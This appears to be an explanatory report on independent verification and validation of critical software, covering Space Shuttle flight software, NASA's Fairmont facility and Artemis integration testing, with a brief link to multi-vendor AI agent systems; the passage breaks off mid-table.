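# Independent verification and validation organizations in space and defense programs, and who could do their work for multi-vendor agent systems

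## What independent verification is and what makes it independent

In independent verification and validation, an organization other than the developer checks a critical system. It is most common for software whose failure could kill people or end a mission. By the early 1990s, most critical US Department of Defense projects used it, according to *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993), a report by a National Research Council expert committee that advised NASA.

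The case for independent verification is that developers struggle to be objective about their own work. Spacecraft software is too large for one person to understand, and a company can deal with that by adding engineers. But extra engineers do not make a team objective, according to NASA's *IV&V Surveillance*, a chapter of the agency's software handbook. Even an in-house test group works beside the programmers and regards the product as partly its own. NASA's verification program reports that problems on the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station came to light well into operations, although the agency's best engineers had worked on both. The program has an interest in reporting this, but the point about objectivity is hard to dispute.

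The difficulty is greater when a system has several suppliers. Each company tests the part it is contracted to build, and nobody may be checking the interfaces between parts. The National Research Council committee observed that when many organizations develop one system, no one can list in advance everything a review of their working methods should cover. Problems go undetected unless someone keeps examining the products themselves, together.

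Verification means checking that a product matches its specification, and validation means checking that it meets its users' needs in real use. NASA's *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* (2022) describes verification as ensuring that "you built it right" and validation as ensuring that "you built the right thing". Engineers seldom separate the two in practice, and "independent verification" is short for both when an organization other than the developer does them. An integration defect is a fault that appears only when separately built parts work together.

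Suppose one company builds a fuel sensor for a rocket and another builds the engine controller that reads it. The sensor's specification requires ten readings a second, each accurate to one percent. Testing the sensor against those numbers is verification. If it meets them on a test stand but fails when the rocket tilts, it passes verification but fails validation, because the specification didn't account for tilt. Now suppose the sensor works in flight, but the controller's engineers designed it to treat a gap of more than a twentieth of a second between readings as a sensor failure and shut down the engine. The readings arrive a tenth of a second apart, so the controller stops the engine just after ignition, even though both companies met their specifications.

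### Technical, managerial and financial independence

The committee defined independence as the checkers' freedom to work without interference or restraint, and judged it along three dimensions.

Technical independence means that the checkers form their own understanding of the system, with their own people and, where possible, their own tools. No one who worked on the development may be on the team. Otherwise, the checkers are likely to repeat the developers' mistakes. If the sensor company's engineers had pictured the fuel tank upright and explained it that way, the checkers would probably have tested it upright too. Shared tools can also pass on errors. Sharing is common because a second flight simulator, for example, may cost too much to build. The committee's remedy was for the checkers to test the shared tool first, in case a fault in it hides a fault in the software.

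Managerial independence means that the checkers choose what to examine, which techniques to use and which problems to pursue, set their own schedule, and report outside the developer's chain of command. The committee wanted them to present findings to the developers and the program's managers at the same time. A developer who sees the findings first can argue them down before anyone else reads them. In the 2004 edition of its verification standard, IEEE 1012, the engineering association IEEE (2005) specified that checkers do not need the developers' prior approval. It also said that without this protection, pressure from colleagues can affect how aggressively checkers test.

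Financial independence means that someone other than the developer or the program under review controls the checkers' budget. Without it, a project in trouble can spend the checking money on fixing its development problems, and the checkers run out of funds before they finish. The committee argued that large software changes and critical deadlines call for wider checking, but noted that deadlines and tight budgets can lead managers to cut it. Under NASA's current standard, the checkers need not control their own budget, as long as they receive enough money to complete the work and nobody uses the funding to put pressure on them.

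A fully independent team can still miss most of a system if its budget is small. The committee distinguished between comprehensive checking of all software and hardware functions, focused checking of the most critical ones, and a limited effort that may amount to cursory monitoring.

### Four ways of arranging it

The committee described four forms in common use. They differ in who hires the checkers, who pays them and who hears what they find.

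| Form | Who checks | Who hires and pays | Who hears the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate contractor, or a team within the customer's organization | The customer, through an office with no direct part in development | That office, with rapid feedback to the developers |
| Modified | A separate contractor | The integrator, which assembles the parts and answers for the whole | The same level of the integrator's management that directs the developers |
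| Internal | A team within the developer's company | The developer's company | Managers at a different level from those over the development team |
| Embedded | Staff who work alongside the development team | The developer's company | The development team's own managers |

The US Navy's Trident submarine program used the classical form, with one Naval laboratory developing the software and another checking it. Both belonged to the Navy, but the committee judged that their management, money and technical work were separate enough to protect the integrity of the checking. The second laboratory was independent of the developer but not of the customer, and a customer can be as anxious as any contractor to see a system delivered on time.

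Large programs often use the modified form, in which an integrator manages the whole development and hires one company to build the software and another to check it. The Shuttle's outside checkers worked under a version of this. The National Research Council committee and IEEE disagree about how independent the checkers are under this arrangement. The committee held that their independence is incomplete because they take direction and funding from the same organization as the developers, and that the separate contracts preserve only some of it. IEEE counted only managerial independence as weakened. It rated financial independence as rigorous because the integrator sets aside a separate budget for checking. The committee's reading seems safer, since an integrator that sets aside a budget can usually reduce it. The checkers' dependence on the integrator matters most for integration defects,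 because the integrator itself chooses the parts and fits them together.

NASA has had a related problem when it lets a developer choose and hire the checker. Because the checking company's contract is with the developer and not with NASA, the agency has trouble learning what the checker found. Checking teams are orders of magnitude smaller than development teams, so they concentrate on the parts they consider riskiest, and those are the parts whose findings NASA struggles to obtain. In response, NASA set up surveillance teams to follow the checkers' work and make sure the results reach the right people. Yet another handbook chapter, NASA's *Software Independent Verification and Validation*, rules out even a perceived conflict of interest between developer and checker. That rule is hard to reconcile with the developer paying the checker.

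Internal checkers already know the system, so they need less time to learn it and cost less. But they share a corporate culture with the developers, which makes them prone to errors of omission, because neither group thinks to ask about things the whole company takes for granted. Embedded checkers also use the developers' own checklists and procedures. The committee thought this form could "only barely" count as independent, because its independence depends entirely on the diligence and integrity of the people involved.

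### Distance and delay

Independence makes verification slower. Representatives of the Air Force's Aeronautical Systems Division told the committee that independent checkers had found errors that would otherwise have been missed, and that the presence of a capable team gave developers a reason to be more careful. But they also reported that the farther the checkers were from the developers' daily work, the longer their findings took to arrive. The committee's statement that timeliness is "inversely proportional" to separation summarizes the Air Force's account of its own experience, not a measured relationship.

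Errors found after a project has approved a design and built on it are harder to correct, because the project has to reopen finished work. The committee considered the constant exchange between checkers and developers the greatest benefit of checking, ahead of the number of errors found. On that view, a remote team loses much of the benefit, however independent it is.

IEEE added a fifth form, called integrated, in its 2004 edition to deal with this. The checkers answer to a separate organization with its own budget, but they work alongside the developers, read unfinished drafts and comment during design reviews. IEEE accepted some loss of technical independence in exchange for speed.

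The trade-off is probably milder than the Air Force's remark suggests. A team can attend the developers' meetings every week and still get its orders and budget from someone else. NASA expects its checkers to join project reviews and inspections while staying outside the development organization. Familiarity is harder to manage, because people who have followed every design decision may struggle to see the result as an outsider would.

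### Quality assurance and audit

Quality assurance is easy to confuse with independent verification. It mainly checks whether the developers followed the required process, such as holding inspections, keeping records and running the planned tests, and it usually belongs to the developer's own organization. *Verification and Validation Without Independence* (Arthur and Nance, 2000) describes it as an internal watchdog that reports, at some level, to the same manager as the developers, and so has little influence when quality competes with schedule and cost. The paper repeats a question from Lewis, an earlier writer on the subject, who asked whether a meat inspector should work for the packing house. The paper argues for independence, and its claim that independent checkers are largely free of a company's internal politics holds only to the extent that the company has no influence over their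 budget.

An audit compares a product or process with existing written criteria, such as a standard or a contract. Outsiders may carry it out, so it can be fully independent, but it does not establish whether the criteria were the right ones. In the rocket example, quality assurance could confirm that both companies had done their inspections, and an audit could confirm that both had honored their contracts, but the engine would still shut down.

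Independent verification overlaps with process auditing. The committee listed compliance with process standards among the aims of independent verification and audits among its methods. But it warned that reviewing the process without a detailed technical look at the product does not guarantee quality. It also thought an exhaustive review of the product too costly, which is why most programs combine process and product reviews.

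### IEEE 1012 and parts that checkers cannot open

IEEE 1012 is the main published standard for this work. IEEE approved the current edition in November 2024 and published it in August 2025 (IEEE, 2025). It covers systems, software, hardware and the interfaces between them, for both new and off-the-shelf products. Its published scope ties the required checks to an integrity level, a grade for how much depends on the item, but does not mention independence.

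IEEE's 2004 edition covers independence in an annex marked "informative", which makes it guidance. The annex links independence to a four-level integrity scale. At level 4, where an error could cause deaths or the loss of a mission, applicable regulations and other standards, rather than the annex itself, generally require the classical form. IEEE considered the modified form appropriate for level 3. Under the edition's sample grading scheme, an error with catastrophic consequences drops to level 3 if the conditions that trigger it are infrequent. This is awkward for integration defects, which may well depend on unusual combinations of conditions. The standard is voluntary, so its force depends on who adopts it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in *Verification, Validation, Reviews, and Audits for Digital Computer Software*, endorsed the 2004 edition for safety systems in nuclear power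 plants, with clarifications and exceptions.

The 2004 edition also advises checkers who cannot see a part's design or code. They can run the part on many inputs and examine the outputs, though this misses any fault that does not affect those outputs. They can add limit checks to the surrounding software so that it rejects implausible data from the part, but these checks are unlikely to cover every situation. Reviewing the developer's test results gives more insight into the design, but IEEE conceded that this is not a totally independent analysis. A good service record elsewhere is less useful if the new system uses the part differently. If these methods do not provide the required assurance, IEEE allowed the project to use the part anyway, provided that it recognized the risk and planned for it.

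A multi-vendor agent system is software in which AI models from two or more companies plan and take actions, such as running code or placing orders. Each company can test its own model but may never see the others' models or the combined system. The integrator sees the combined system, often without access to the inside of any model, and if it checks the whole, it is checking its own work. An independent check would therefore have to come from another organization, which would need enough access to every supplier's part to find faults in how the parts work together.

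## Space Shuttle flight software: checking two contractors' programs against each other

In 1986 the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch, and its crew died. The investigations that followed also examined the flight software, though it had not caused the accident. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the presidential commission, wrote that NASA managers had suggested cutting expensive tests because the Shuttle had been flying for so long. He thought NASA should resist this, because even a small change to one part of a program can cause errors in another.

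In January 1988 a National Research Council panel reported that IBM, which wrote the Shuttle's main flight software, also carried out its "independent" verification, with some checks by NASA's Johnson Space Center. The panel recommended giving that responsibility to organizations outside both the Shuttle program and the NASA centers that developed and operated the vehicle. A House committee also called for independent verification that March. In May NASA expanded an existing contract with the software company Intermetrics to include this verification.

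NASA took only part of the panel's advice. Intermetrics was separate from IBM, but it got its orders and budget from the Shuttle program office, which also directed IBM. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress, objected to this arrangement in *Space Shuttle* (1991) and recommended checkers outside the program office's control. A NASA steering group had also wanted an independent oversight office, but GAO reported that the group met only once, in June 1988, and dissolved before finishing its work. Program officials replied that the software already had enough oversight.

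### Two programs in one vehicle

The Shuttle carried five flight computers. Four ran identical copies of IBM's primary software, so that if one computer broke, the others could continue. This gave little protection against software errors, because all four copies contained the same ones. Orr, who had worked on verifying the primary software, describes an example in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (2015). In September 1981, the crew of the second Shuttle flight was practicing an emergency landing in Spain in a simulator when the primary computers froze. A second run of one routine had begun before the first had finished, and the program had jumped to an arbitrary place in its own code. The crew switched to the fifth computer, which took over successfully.

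The fifth computer ran backup software that Rockwell had written separately. The backup had about 90,000 lines of code, compared with at least 400,000 in the primary software. It could complete an ascent or a return to Earth and keep the vehicle under control in orbit, but could do little more. During ascent and return, it monitored everything the primary software did so that it could take over. Because a second company wrote the backup, it was less likely to contain the same errors as IBM's primary software. But the two companies' programs also had to exchange data and select the same next action for the vehicle.

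Orr describes an integration defect from March 1983, five years before NASA hired Intermetrics. Before launch, the primary software sent the backup a set of guidance values adjusted for that day's winds. After a change to its software, the primary sent four of these values in the reverse of the order the backup expected. The primary would have flown correctly, but the backup's guidance would have failed if the crew had switched to it during ascent. IBM's testers had released the change without checking it on the backup's side, and the first test of the two programs together exposed the defect. Orr lists the defect as never flown, while the National Research Council committee wrote in 1993 that the Shuttle had flown with it. Orr's account is probably more reliable because it identifies the test that caught the defect during preparations for a particular flight.

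The committee observed that each contractor had an incentive to consider only its own components, so errors could go unnoticed in areas that nobody was responsible for. IBM's inspectors compared the code with a written description of the interface, including names, units, ranges and update rates, but did not check whether Rockwell's program matched that description. NASA gave the contractors no common guidelines for coding or verification, and some contractors treated their procedures as proprietary.

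Testing the programs together was also difficult. According to Orr, until NASA finished upgrading the Shuttle's computers in 1991, the facility that developers used could run only one three-computer test at a time. A joint test therefore took up the whole facility.

### What Intermetrics found

By 1992 the program office planned to end the Intermetrics contract, and NASA asked the committee whether it should. The committee answered that July in the National Research Council's *Independent Verification and Validation for Space Shuttle Flight Software* (1992). Since 1988, Intermetrics and a subcontractor that checked the engine software had written or prompted 37 discrepancy reports, the program's formal records of software errors. Twelve were in the most severe class, for errors that could destroy the Shuttle or kill its crew. Three more could have been equally deadly, but only in situations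 that flight procedures ruled out or that the Shuttle wasn't built to handle.

Four of the twelve severe errors were in how the primary and backup software interacted. One could have shut down all the main engines. The other three could have caused the loss of the orbiter and crew if the crew had needed the backup while aborting an ascent. Intermetrics assigned staff to study the interaction between the two programs, which neither developer's inspections covered.

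The program graded errors by their consequences, not their likelihood. Three of the four errors would have mattered only if an abort and a primary software failure had happened on the same ascent, which was improbable. But the backup existed for emergencies, and an error that appeared only in an emergency could stay hidden through years of normal flights.

IBM and Rockwell objected to the National Research Council committee's conclusion that the software process was inadequate without independent verification. Each said the evidence did not support this for its own part of the work. The committee replied that it had judged the process as a whole, and called the objections parochial. It also explained that it had not examined the document defining the interface between the two programs. It was concerned that each program might contain errors in implementing that document's requirements that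 the developers' own testing had not removed.

Another set of defects arose when NASA upgraded to computers that used 20 bits instead of 16 to specify a location in memory. Programmers mistakenly used some bits that the new processor reserved for its internal instructions, and running the affected code would have sent the program to unknown locations. Intermetrics wrote five reports on this. The Shuttle program put them in its two lowest classes because the correction required changes only to documents and to the compiler, the tool that translates programmers' code into machine instructions. The committee noted that the consequences could have been much worse if nobody had addressed the problem.

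Intermetrics also supplied that compiler. Its familiarity with the tool may have helped it recognize the problem, but the company was partly checking its own product. The committee rated the checkers' technical independence as good overall and their managerial and financial independence as slight.

### What got through on Endeavour

In May 1992, on the first flight of the Shuttle Endeavour, the crew was trying to reach an Intelsat communications satellite that needed repair. The software that calculated the engine firings for the approach could not settle on a solution, because it stored the Shuttle's position and velocity in double precision but the limits on the calculation in single precision, which keeps fewer digits. NASA nearly abandoned the rescue before the ground sent up a value that allowed the software to work.

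NASA's requirements had specified the precision of these variables, and IBM's code followed them. A senior member of IBM's technical staff told *Aviation Week* that the software was "properly coded" and had passed its preflight tests. The routine had passed verification but failed validation, because the requirement was wrong. The National Research Council committee wrote that NASA and its contractors then "all pointed fingers at each other."

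This defect was in IBM's program. IBM's inspection procedure did not prohibit mixing single-precision and double-precision values. Rockwell had a rule aimed at similar problems, which required its programmers to justify in writing any assignment of a double-precision value to a single-precision variable. The committee recommended that NASA make its contractors share such experience.

Intermetrics might have found the error. After an earlier precision problem, the program's software control board asked the developers and Intermetrics to look for others. Intermetrics built a tool that found more than 3,400 places in the primary software where a value passed between variables of different precision. It sorted them by whether the most significant digits, the least significant digits or none would be lost. But before a flight in 1991, the program saved money by limiting the detailed analysis to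 functions it considered critical to safety, which did not include the rendezvous routine. Intermetrics did not search the backup software because it lacked the time and resources.

The committee thought that if Intermetrics had been able to continue, it "may well have discovered" the error, or at least recommended resolving every mismatch. This is plausible, but with thousands of candidate errors to review, the analysts could still have judged this one harmless. The lesson about managerial independence is clearer, because the control board that approved software changes also decided which functions Intermetrics could investigate, and Intermetrics had no higher authority to appeal to.

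### The attempt to cancel the contract

The program office intended to end the contract by October 1992. The contract cost $3.2 million a year, out of more than $100 million for all Shuttle software. The office acknowledged that the checking had been valuable and said it would have continued a strong program if cost were not a concern. But it considered the developers' own process mature enough to do without outside checkers, and thought the money could do more good elsewhere.

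Intermetrics had already gone from 40 people covering 15 functions to 24 people covering six. It no longer checked the programming tools or the management of redundant equipment, for example. IBM and Rockwell together had 238 people on the software, about ten for every checker.

The committee disagreed that age had made the software safe. Programmers were still changing it, and the two latest updates were 28,000 and 32,000 lines, while no earlier update had exceeded about 12,000. The second of the two large updates introduced the error on Endeavour. Repeated changes also make a program's structure harder to follow, and many of the original developers had left. The number of detected errors was falling, but one error could destroy a vehicle, so the committee gave more weight to the potentially catastrophic errors that Intermetrics had found and the developers had missed.

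The committee compared the contract's cost with the roughly $2 billion that NASA had spent to replace Challenger. At that replacement cost, the contract would have paid for itself if it prevented the loss of one orbiter about every 600 years, even without counting the crew. But this doesn't show that the contract was the best use of the money. The committee recognized that the program had to decide where spending would reduce risk most, and said that nobody could accurately compare the risk from software with other risks. It concluded that checking should continue partly because it had heard no specific proposal for a better use of the funds.

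The committee also considered whether NASA could do the work itself. The safety office at the Johnson Space Center had proposed taking over some of it, but its staff would have checked only whether the developers followed their procedures, not evaluated the software. NASA told the committee that none of its offices had the people or expertise to replace Intermetrics quickly. IBM estimated that a new employee needed at least two years to understand the flight software.

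NASA accepted the recommendation and made the checking permanent. But the National Research Council committee noted that the checkers still reported to the Shuttle program office, contrary to advice given in 1988 and 1991.

### Counting errors before and after 1988

The 12 severe errors are good evidence that Intermetrics found problems the developers had missed up to that point. It is unclear how many would have reached a flight, because after the developers released an update, NASA and its contractors ran it in an integration laboratory and in the crew training simulator, and any of those tests might have exposed the same errors.

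Orr's figures suggest that some would have been caught. He counts 17 severe errors in released versions of the primary software. The primary software team found ten of them, the crew simulator four, the integration laboratory two and another NASA contractor one. None appeared in flight. He credits none to Intermetrics, but the 15 errors he describes individually were all found by the end of April 1988, before Intermetrics started, so his count is weak evidence about its work.

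Zelkowitz and Rus, two software engineers at the Fraunhofer Center in Maryland, later analyzed Intermetrics' own records. In *The Role of Independent Verification and Validation* (2001), they counted about 780 issues that the checkers had raised between 1988 and mid-1999. They found that only one severe error had flown since 1988, in code that never ran. Their fuller paper, *Defect evolution in a product line environment* (2004), reports that nine flew before 1988. NASA's verification facility, which by then managed the checking contract, funded the research.

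Much of the drop from nine to one probably had causes other than independent checking. The Shuttle did not fly for more than two years after the Challenger accident, and IBM and others used the time to search the software again. According to Orr, they found five severe errors that had already flown, all before NASA hired Intermetrics. He dates the last flight with a severe error in the primary software to 1986. Test capacity also grew after the computer upgrade. Zelkowitz and Rus acknowledged that other improvements might have affected error detection, though they were confident that independent checking had helped.

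An issue in these records was a question for the developers to answer, and many turned out not to be errors. About a third concerned documentation. Zelkowitz and Rus examined the 164 issues in the top three severity classes. Of these, 80 led to a correction or a proposed change in the software, 64 required no action, and 20 led the developers to reconsider or explain their tests. Thirteen of the 80 could have endangered the vehicle or its mission, and five of those were in the most severe class and were found only after the developers had released the software. The checkers mostly read the code and evaluated the developers' tests, and seldom ran tests themselves.

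The records also indicate where the issues were:

| Location | Most severe class | Second and third classes | Two lowest classes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary software | 7 | 91 | 361 | 459 |
| Backup software | 8 | 42 | 185 | 235 |
| Both | 3 | 13 | 63 | 79 |
| Unknown | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The backup had more of the most severe issues than the primary, although it was less than a quarter of the primary's size. Three of the 18 most severe issues involved both programs, a smaller share than the four in twelve that the committee had reported in 1992. The two sets of records differ because many issues never became discrepancy reports.

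The table probably understates the number of integration defects, because it counts issues by location and so can assign a disagreement between the two companies' programs to only one of them. Zelkowitz and Rus describe two severe issues of this kind from the early 1990s that were still open in 1999, both recorded under the backup alone. The backup's requirements did not specify part of what it should do when a mission was aborted, so the two programs handled the abort differently. NASA did not consider either issue critical to operations, and the checkers closed both after the study.

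## NASA's verification facility in West Virginia: money, coverage and the Artemis software

The outside reviewers of the Shuttle's software depended on the program office that directed the developers, and that office nearly ended the reviewers' contract to save money. In 1993 NASA established an agency-wide verification program with its own budget and building in Fairmont, West Virginia. Engineers there have since reviewed software for many of NASA's best-known missions, including the James Webb Space Telescope and the Perseverance Mars rover.

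According to NASA, the Goddard Space Flight Center in Maryland administers the Fairmont facility, and the safety office at headquarters provides "functional guidance". The manager of a spacecraft project therefore has no direct authority over the people who check its software. The separation is weaker for Goddard's own spacecraft projects, some of which the facility reviews.

### Congress and the building

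Congress chose the facility's location through an earmark. In October 1991 it required NASA to give West Virginia University $10 million for a verification facility, according to *NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Program* (2014), an audit of the program's spending by the NASA Office of Inspector General. NASA made the grant to the university's non-profit research corporation, which finished the building in May 1994 at a total cost of $12 million.

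Under the grant, the corporation would own the building and pay to run it. In June 1993, during construction, a university official wrote to Senator Robert Byrd and Representative Alan Mollohan of West Virginia, asking them to help get NASA to cover the running costs. The auditors could not determine what either man did about the letter. NASA agreed to pay the following month, and over the next 20 years it paid the corporation about $82.8 million, nearly seven times what the building had cost. The auditors concluded that NASA had never been legally obliged to pay.

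Some of the charges had little to do with spacecraft software. In 2010 NASA paid $993,000, including $145,000 for a roofing consultant, to replace the roof of a building it did not own. The corporation also added a 26 percent overhead charge to many purchases, including $10,930 worth of ham for a students' day in the park.

In 2013 NASA spent $3.41 million running the program's original building, which housed about 47 of its staff, and $556,128 renting space next door for about 144 others. The auditors estimated that NASA could save up to $9.7 million over four years by moving its civil servants to Goddard and giving up the original building, though higher salaries in Maryland could offset as much as $2.3 million of that. Program officials had tried to negotiate lower charges, but a university official told the auditors that the university was not interested and did not mind whether NASA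 stayed. NASA agreed to study the alternatives, and the program is still in Fairmont.

Congress's interest also brought the program money that NASA had not requested. For 2014, the president's budget proposed $31.3 million, enough to check nine projects. Congress set a minimum of $39.1 million, and the extra $7.8 million paid for four more, including the OSIRIS-REx asteroid mission and the InSight Mars lander. NASA could not spend that money on anything else. The Shuttle's checkers had lacked this protection, though Congress would have to renew it each year.

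The program has reason to keep West Virginia's legislators interested. NASA's *Economic Output, Education, and More* summarizes the highlights the program reported for 2022, which include its work on missions, an estimated $139.2 million in economic output for the state, and 9,600 interactions with students.

Fairmont's budget divides into money for checking and money for facility and program operations:

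| Fiscal year | Facility and program operations | Checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013, spent | $12.3 million | $25.2 million | $37.5 million |
| 2014, budgeted | $13.6 million | $25.5 million | $39.1 million |
| 2018, as planned in 2014 | $13.0 million | $18.0 million | $31.0 million |

A third of the 2013 spending went to operations, a category that appears to include civil servants' salaries, training, public affairs and school outreach as well as the building. These costs change little when the budget does, so cuts mostly reduce the checking. Under the 2014 plan, the total budget would have been 17 percent lower in 2018 than in 2013, and the money for checking 29 percent lower.

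### Projects that went unchecked

NASA selected 17 projects for independent verification in 2014 and funded 13. One of the 13, the TESS planet-hunting telescope, received only a study of how much checking it needed. The four unfunded projects were all satellite missions, and their teams had to accept the risk or find another way to reduce it.

One of the four was TDRS-L, a communications relay satellite. Its predecessor, TDRS-K, had also gone without a review because NASA identified its software as a candidate in 2009 but did not have the money. The project's managers arranged some extra checking, which the NASA Office of Inspector General considered technically independent of the developer, but not managerially or financially independent. After launch, TDRS-K's flight software allowed noise from a gyro, an instrument that senses which way the satellite is pointing, to interfere with orbit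 operations. The satellite had trouble reaching its proper orbit, and ground controllers had to send up a software change.

The auditors cautioned that Fairmont might not have found the fault. But its staff had listed "achieving orbit" as a high-risk capability of the software, so they would probably have examined the part that controlled the gyro, where the fault was. The case is weaker evidence for managerial and financial independence, since a fully independent team could also have missed it.

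The project did not record the fault in its risk database, so later projects with similar gyros could not easily learn from it. NASA also had not required the project to record that it had gone without independent verification. In January 2013 the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which advises NASA and Congress, recommended that projects without independent verification obtain a formal waiver. NASA introduced one that December. The auditors thought it incomplete because projects did not have to document why they had accepted the risk, and NASA agreed to require this.

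Ten years earlier, an Inspector General audit, reproduced in SpaceRef's *NASA OIG* (2003), found that NASA had never given the Fairmont facility a complete list of its software projects. Fairmont's staff tried to compile one by contacting NASA centers and searching the agency's websites, but they missed some projects, including a $72 million laboratory for fluid and combustion experiments on the International Space Station. After the auditors raised the case, the project's managers decided that the laboratory needed independent verification.

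The 2003 audit also found that NASA's contract with the California Institute of Technology, which runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), did not require independent verification. JPL manages many of NASA's planetary missions. NASA added the requirement to the next contract, which took effect that October.

JPL's missions often combine several suppliers' work. In 1999 JPL lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because of an integration defect. Lockheed Martin's software supplied thruster data in English units, but JPL's navigation software was written for metric ones. NASA's *SWE-141*, the handbook chapter on which projects need independent verification, attributes the loss partly to a lack of comprehensive independent validation. Fairmont had done some work on the mission. NASA's *IV&V Past Projects* lists the program that included the orbiter as "Complete (IA)", where "IA" probably stands for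 independent assessment, a more limited review.

### Who decides what gets checked

NASA now requires independent verification for every human spaceflight project and for any project that costs more than $1 billion over its lifetime or carries significant radioactive material. It also requires it for mid-sized projects, mostly those costing between $250 million and $1 billion, if their payloads are in the two classes for which NASA tolerates the least risk.

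NASA can also add projects. Its chief of safety used to choose them, but the latest version of the rule gives that choice to the heads of the mission directorates, the divisions that run the projects. This weakens managerial independence, because a directorate head worried about cost or schedule has a reason not to add a project.

If the Fairmont facility cannot afford to check a project that qualifies, the project must pay for the work itself or obtain a waiver. A project that pays then controls at least part of the checkers' funding. Fairmont does the work unless NASA approves another provider.

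According to the 2014 audit, a board recommends which projects to fund. The chief of safety chairs it, but its members include the director of Goddard and representatives of every mission directorate. The organizations under review therefore help advise on how Fairmont divides its money, though they do not make the final decision.

### Contractors become civil servants

Until recently, private companies employed most of the Fairmont program's staff. In May 2014 the program had 224 contractors, 44 civil servants and five university employees. About 80 of the contractors worked outside Fairmont, elsewhere in the country, including 22 at four NASA centers.

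In February 2026 NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, announced a plan to bring core technical jobs into the civil service. In a May memo to staff, published in NASA Watch's *NASA Wallops/ NASA IV&V* (2026), Goddard's acting director said the center's first conversions to civil service jobs would be at Fairmont. NASA hired 51 people there, and 49 of them took the oath at a ceremony on August 10, according to NASA (2026).

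The hiring may not have added checkers. Fletcher Newell, the engineer NASA profiled for the occasion, had worked at Fairmont as a contractor since early 2025. Making contractors NASA employees removes one possible conflict of interest, since a contractor's employer may want other business from NASA or from the developers. It does not make the checkers more independent of NASA.

NASA also expects to shrink to about 15,000 employees by the end of 2026, the fewest since 1960, according to SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*, an account of the safety panel's latest annual report. NASA's announcement about Fairmont did not give the program's current budget or total staff, and the 2014 audit appears to be the most recent detailed public account of either.

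### How a review works

The checkers first develop their own understanding of the spacecraft, its goals and its operating conditions, which they document and update throughout the project. They also prepare an execution plan. Under NASA's *IVV 09-1* (2023), the program's own procedure, this plan covers the schedule, the data the checkers will receive and their rights to see proprietary or classified information. They must negotiate the plan with the project, so a project can influence the review even though it does not direct the checkers.

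Fairmont cannot check everything, so the next step is to rank the spacecraft's capabilities by risk. Whitman and Starn, in *Adaptive Independent Verification and Validation (IV&V) Reduces Risk of Software Impacting Safety*, describe how the teams on NASA's Moon program do this. The two worked at Fairmont for the engineering contractor SAIC. Checkers score each capability on three scales:

- how bad the worst outcome would be if it failed
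- how much it depends on software
- how likely the software is to contain defects

The checkers use the first two scores to set a target level of confidence. The third gives the confidence they have before doing any work, based on factors such as the software's complexity and the developer's practices. Their work needs to make up the difference.

Suppose the target confidence for the command that separates a capsule from its rocket is 90 on a scale of 100, and the developer's practices justify 60. The checkers would plan enough analysis to add 30 points. If the developer's practices justified 90, the checkers would do no analysis. As the work proceeds, a tool adds confidence based on how many of the program's standard objectives the analysis has met and how rigorous it was, and subtracts confidence for unresolved defects. The calculation uses Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematical method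 that distinguishes a lack of evidence for a claim from evidence against it.

Whitman and Starn warn that these scores do not measure reliability. A score of 90 does not mean that the software will work nine times out of ten. The scores help managers compare capabilities and move people between them, but they depend on the checkers' judgment of the developer. If the checkers overrate a developer's practices, the method will direct them to look elsewhere.

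For each capability they select, the checkers write down the conclusion they want to reach. Whitman and Starn give the example of heaters that could damage a spacecraft's instruments if they failed to switch off. The checkers would want to show that the thermal control system prevents this. They would break that conclusion into smaller claims, for example that the design includes thermostats, that a heater left on would stay below the damaging temperature, and that the developer's tests show the system can detect a runaway heater, isolate it and recover.

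The checkers analyze the software throughout its development. They read the requirements as a set, because a requirement that looks correct alone may conflict with another or leave a gap. In the heater example, they would check that some requirement covers a stuck switch. They then trace the requirements into the design and the design into the code, and check whether the planned tests would expose a failure. At each stage they ask whether the software will do what it should, avoid doing what it shouldn't, and respond properly when something goes wrong.

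When the checkers find a defect, they write an issue report and track it until it is closed. Reports in the two most severe classes get an extra internal review before they go to the project, which should reduce false alarms. The checkers also attend the project's milestone reviews and recommend whether it should proceed, but the project's managers decide.

Little public information exists on how many serious defects this process finds. For 2022, the program reported closing 26 high-priority risks affecting 15 projects, and 21 of those risks were directly related to software assurance. The count covers "internal and external" risks, so it may include risks to the Fairmont facility's own work as well as to the missions.

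### Artemis: three programs and one launch

In Artemis, NASA's program to return astronauts to the Moon, separate organizations build the systems used in a single launch. The Space Launch System (SLS) program is responsible for the rocket, the Orion program for the crew capsule and the Exploration Ground Systems program for the launch equipment. Each program has its own managers and budget. On the early missions, the company United Launch Alliance supplies the rocket's upper stage, which has its own computers and software.

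NASA does the integration itself, but its central office had few resources for this and relied on people in the three programs. NASA's 2021 budget request included about $75 million for integration, out of about $4 billion for the three programs (Sloss, 2020, *ASAP urges NASA to build cross-program computer test capability for Artemis*).

In October 2020 the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel criticized how NASA tested the Artemis systems together. Each program tested its own computers in its own laboratory and used emulators (software or equipment that imitates another system) in place of the other programs' computers. Paul Hill, a panel member and former NASA flight director, said there was "no end-to-end integrated avionics and software test capability" and that the panel had "grave concern" about the plans. Engineers elsewhere in NASA had reached similar conclusions the month before, in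 a report that the agency withheld as proprietary.

NASA replied that it was already testing the systems end to end. Its laboratories used real flight hardware and software as well as emulators, and its teams had run thousands of simulated SLS flights. Before the first launch, it would connect the actual rocket, capsule and ground systems at the Kennedy Space Center and rehearse the countdown.

NASA's reply did not fully address the panel's concern. Each program built emulators of its own system for the others, which made the programs less likely to misread each other's specifications. But an emulator may leave out a delay or an odd response of the real computer's. A rehearsal with the connected vehicle at Kennedy would avoid this problem, but it could not take the software through launch and ascent. Even the shared laboratory the panel wanted would have had to simulate the engines and much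 of the other equipment.

### The combined simulation

Fairmont's engineers had been working on a different approach. They joined simulations of the rocket, capsule and ground systems in a single environment called ARRISTOTLE, which runs entirely in software. NASA's *IV&V JSTAR Projects* and a set of 2019 slides from NASA show where the parts came from:

| Part of the launch system | Who tests the real part | What stands in for it in ARRISTOTLE |
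|---|---|---|
| SLS core stage and boosters | The SLS program, in Alabama | A simulation from NASA's Marshall center, with flight-computer models built at Fairmont |
| Upper stage | United Launch Alliance | A basic Fairmont model of the main interfaces |
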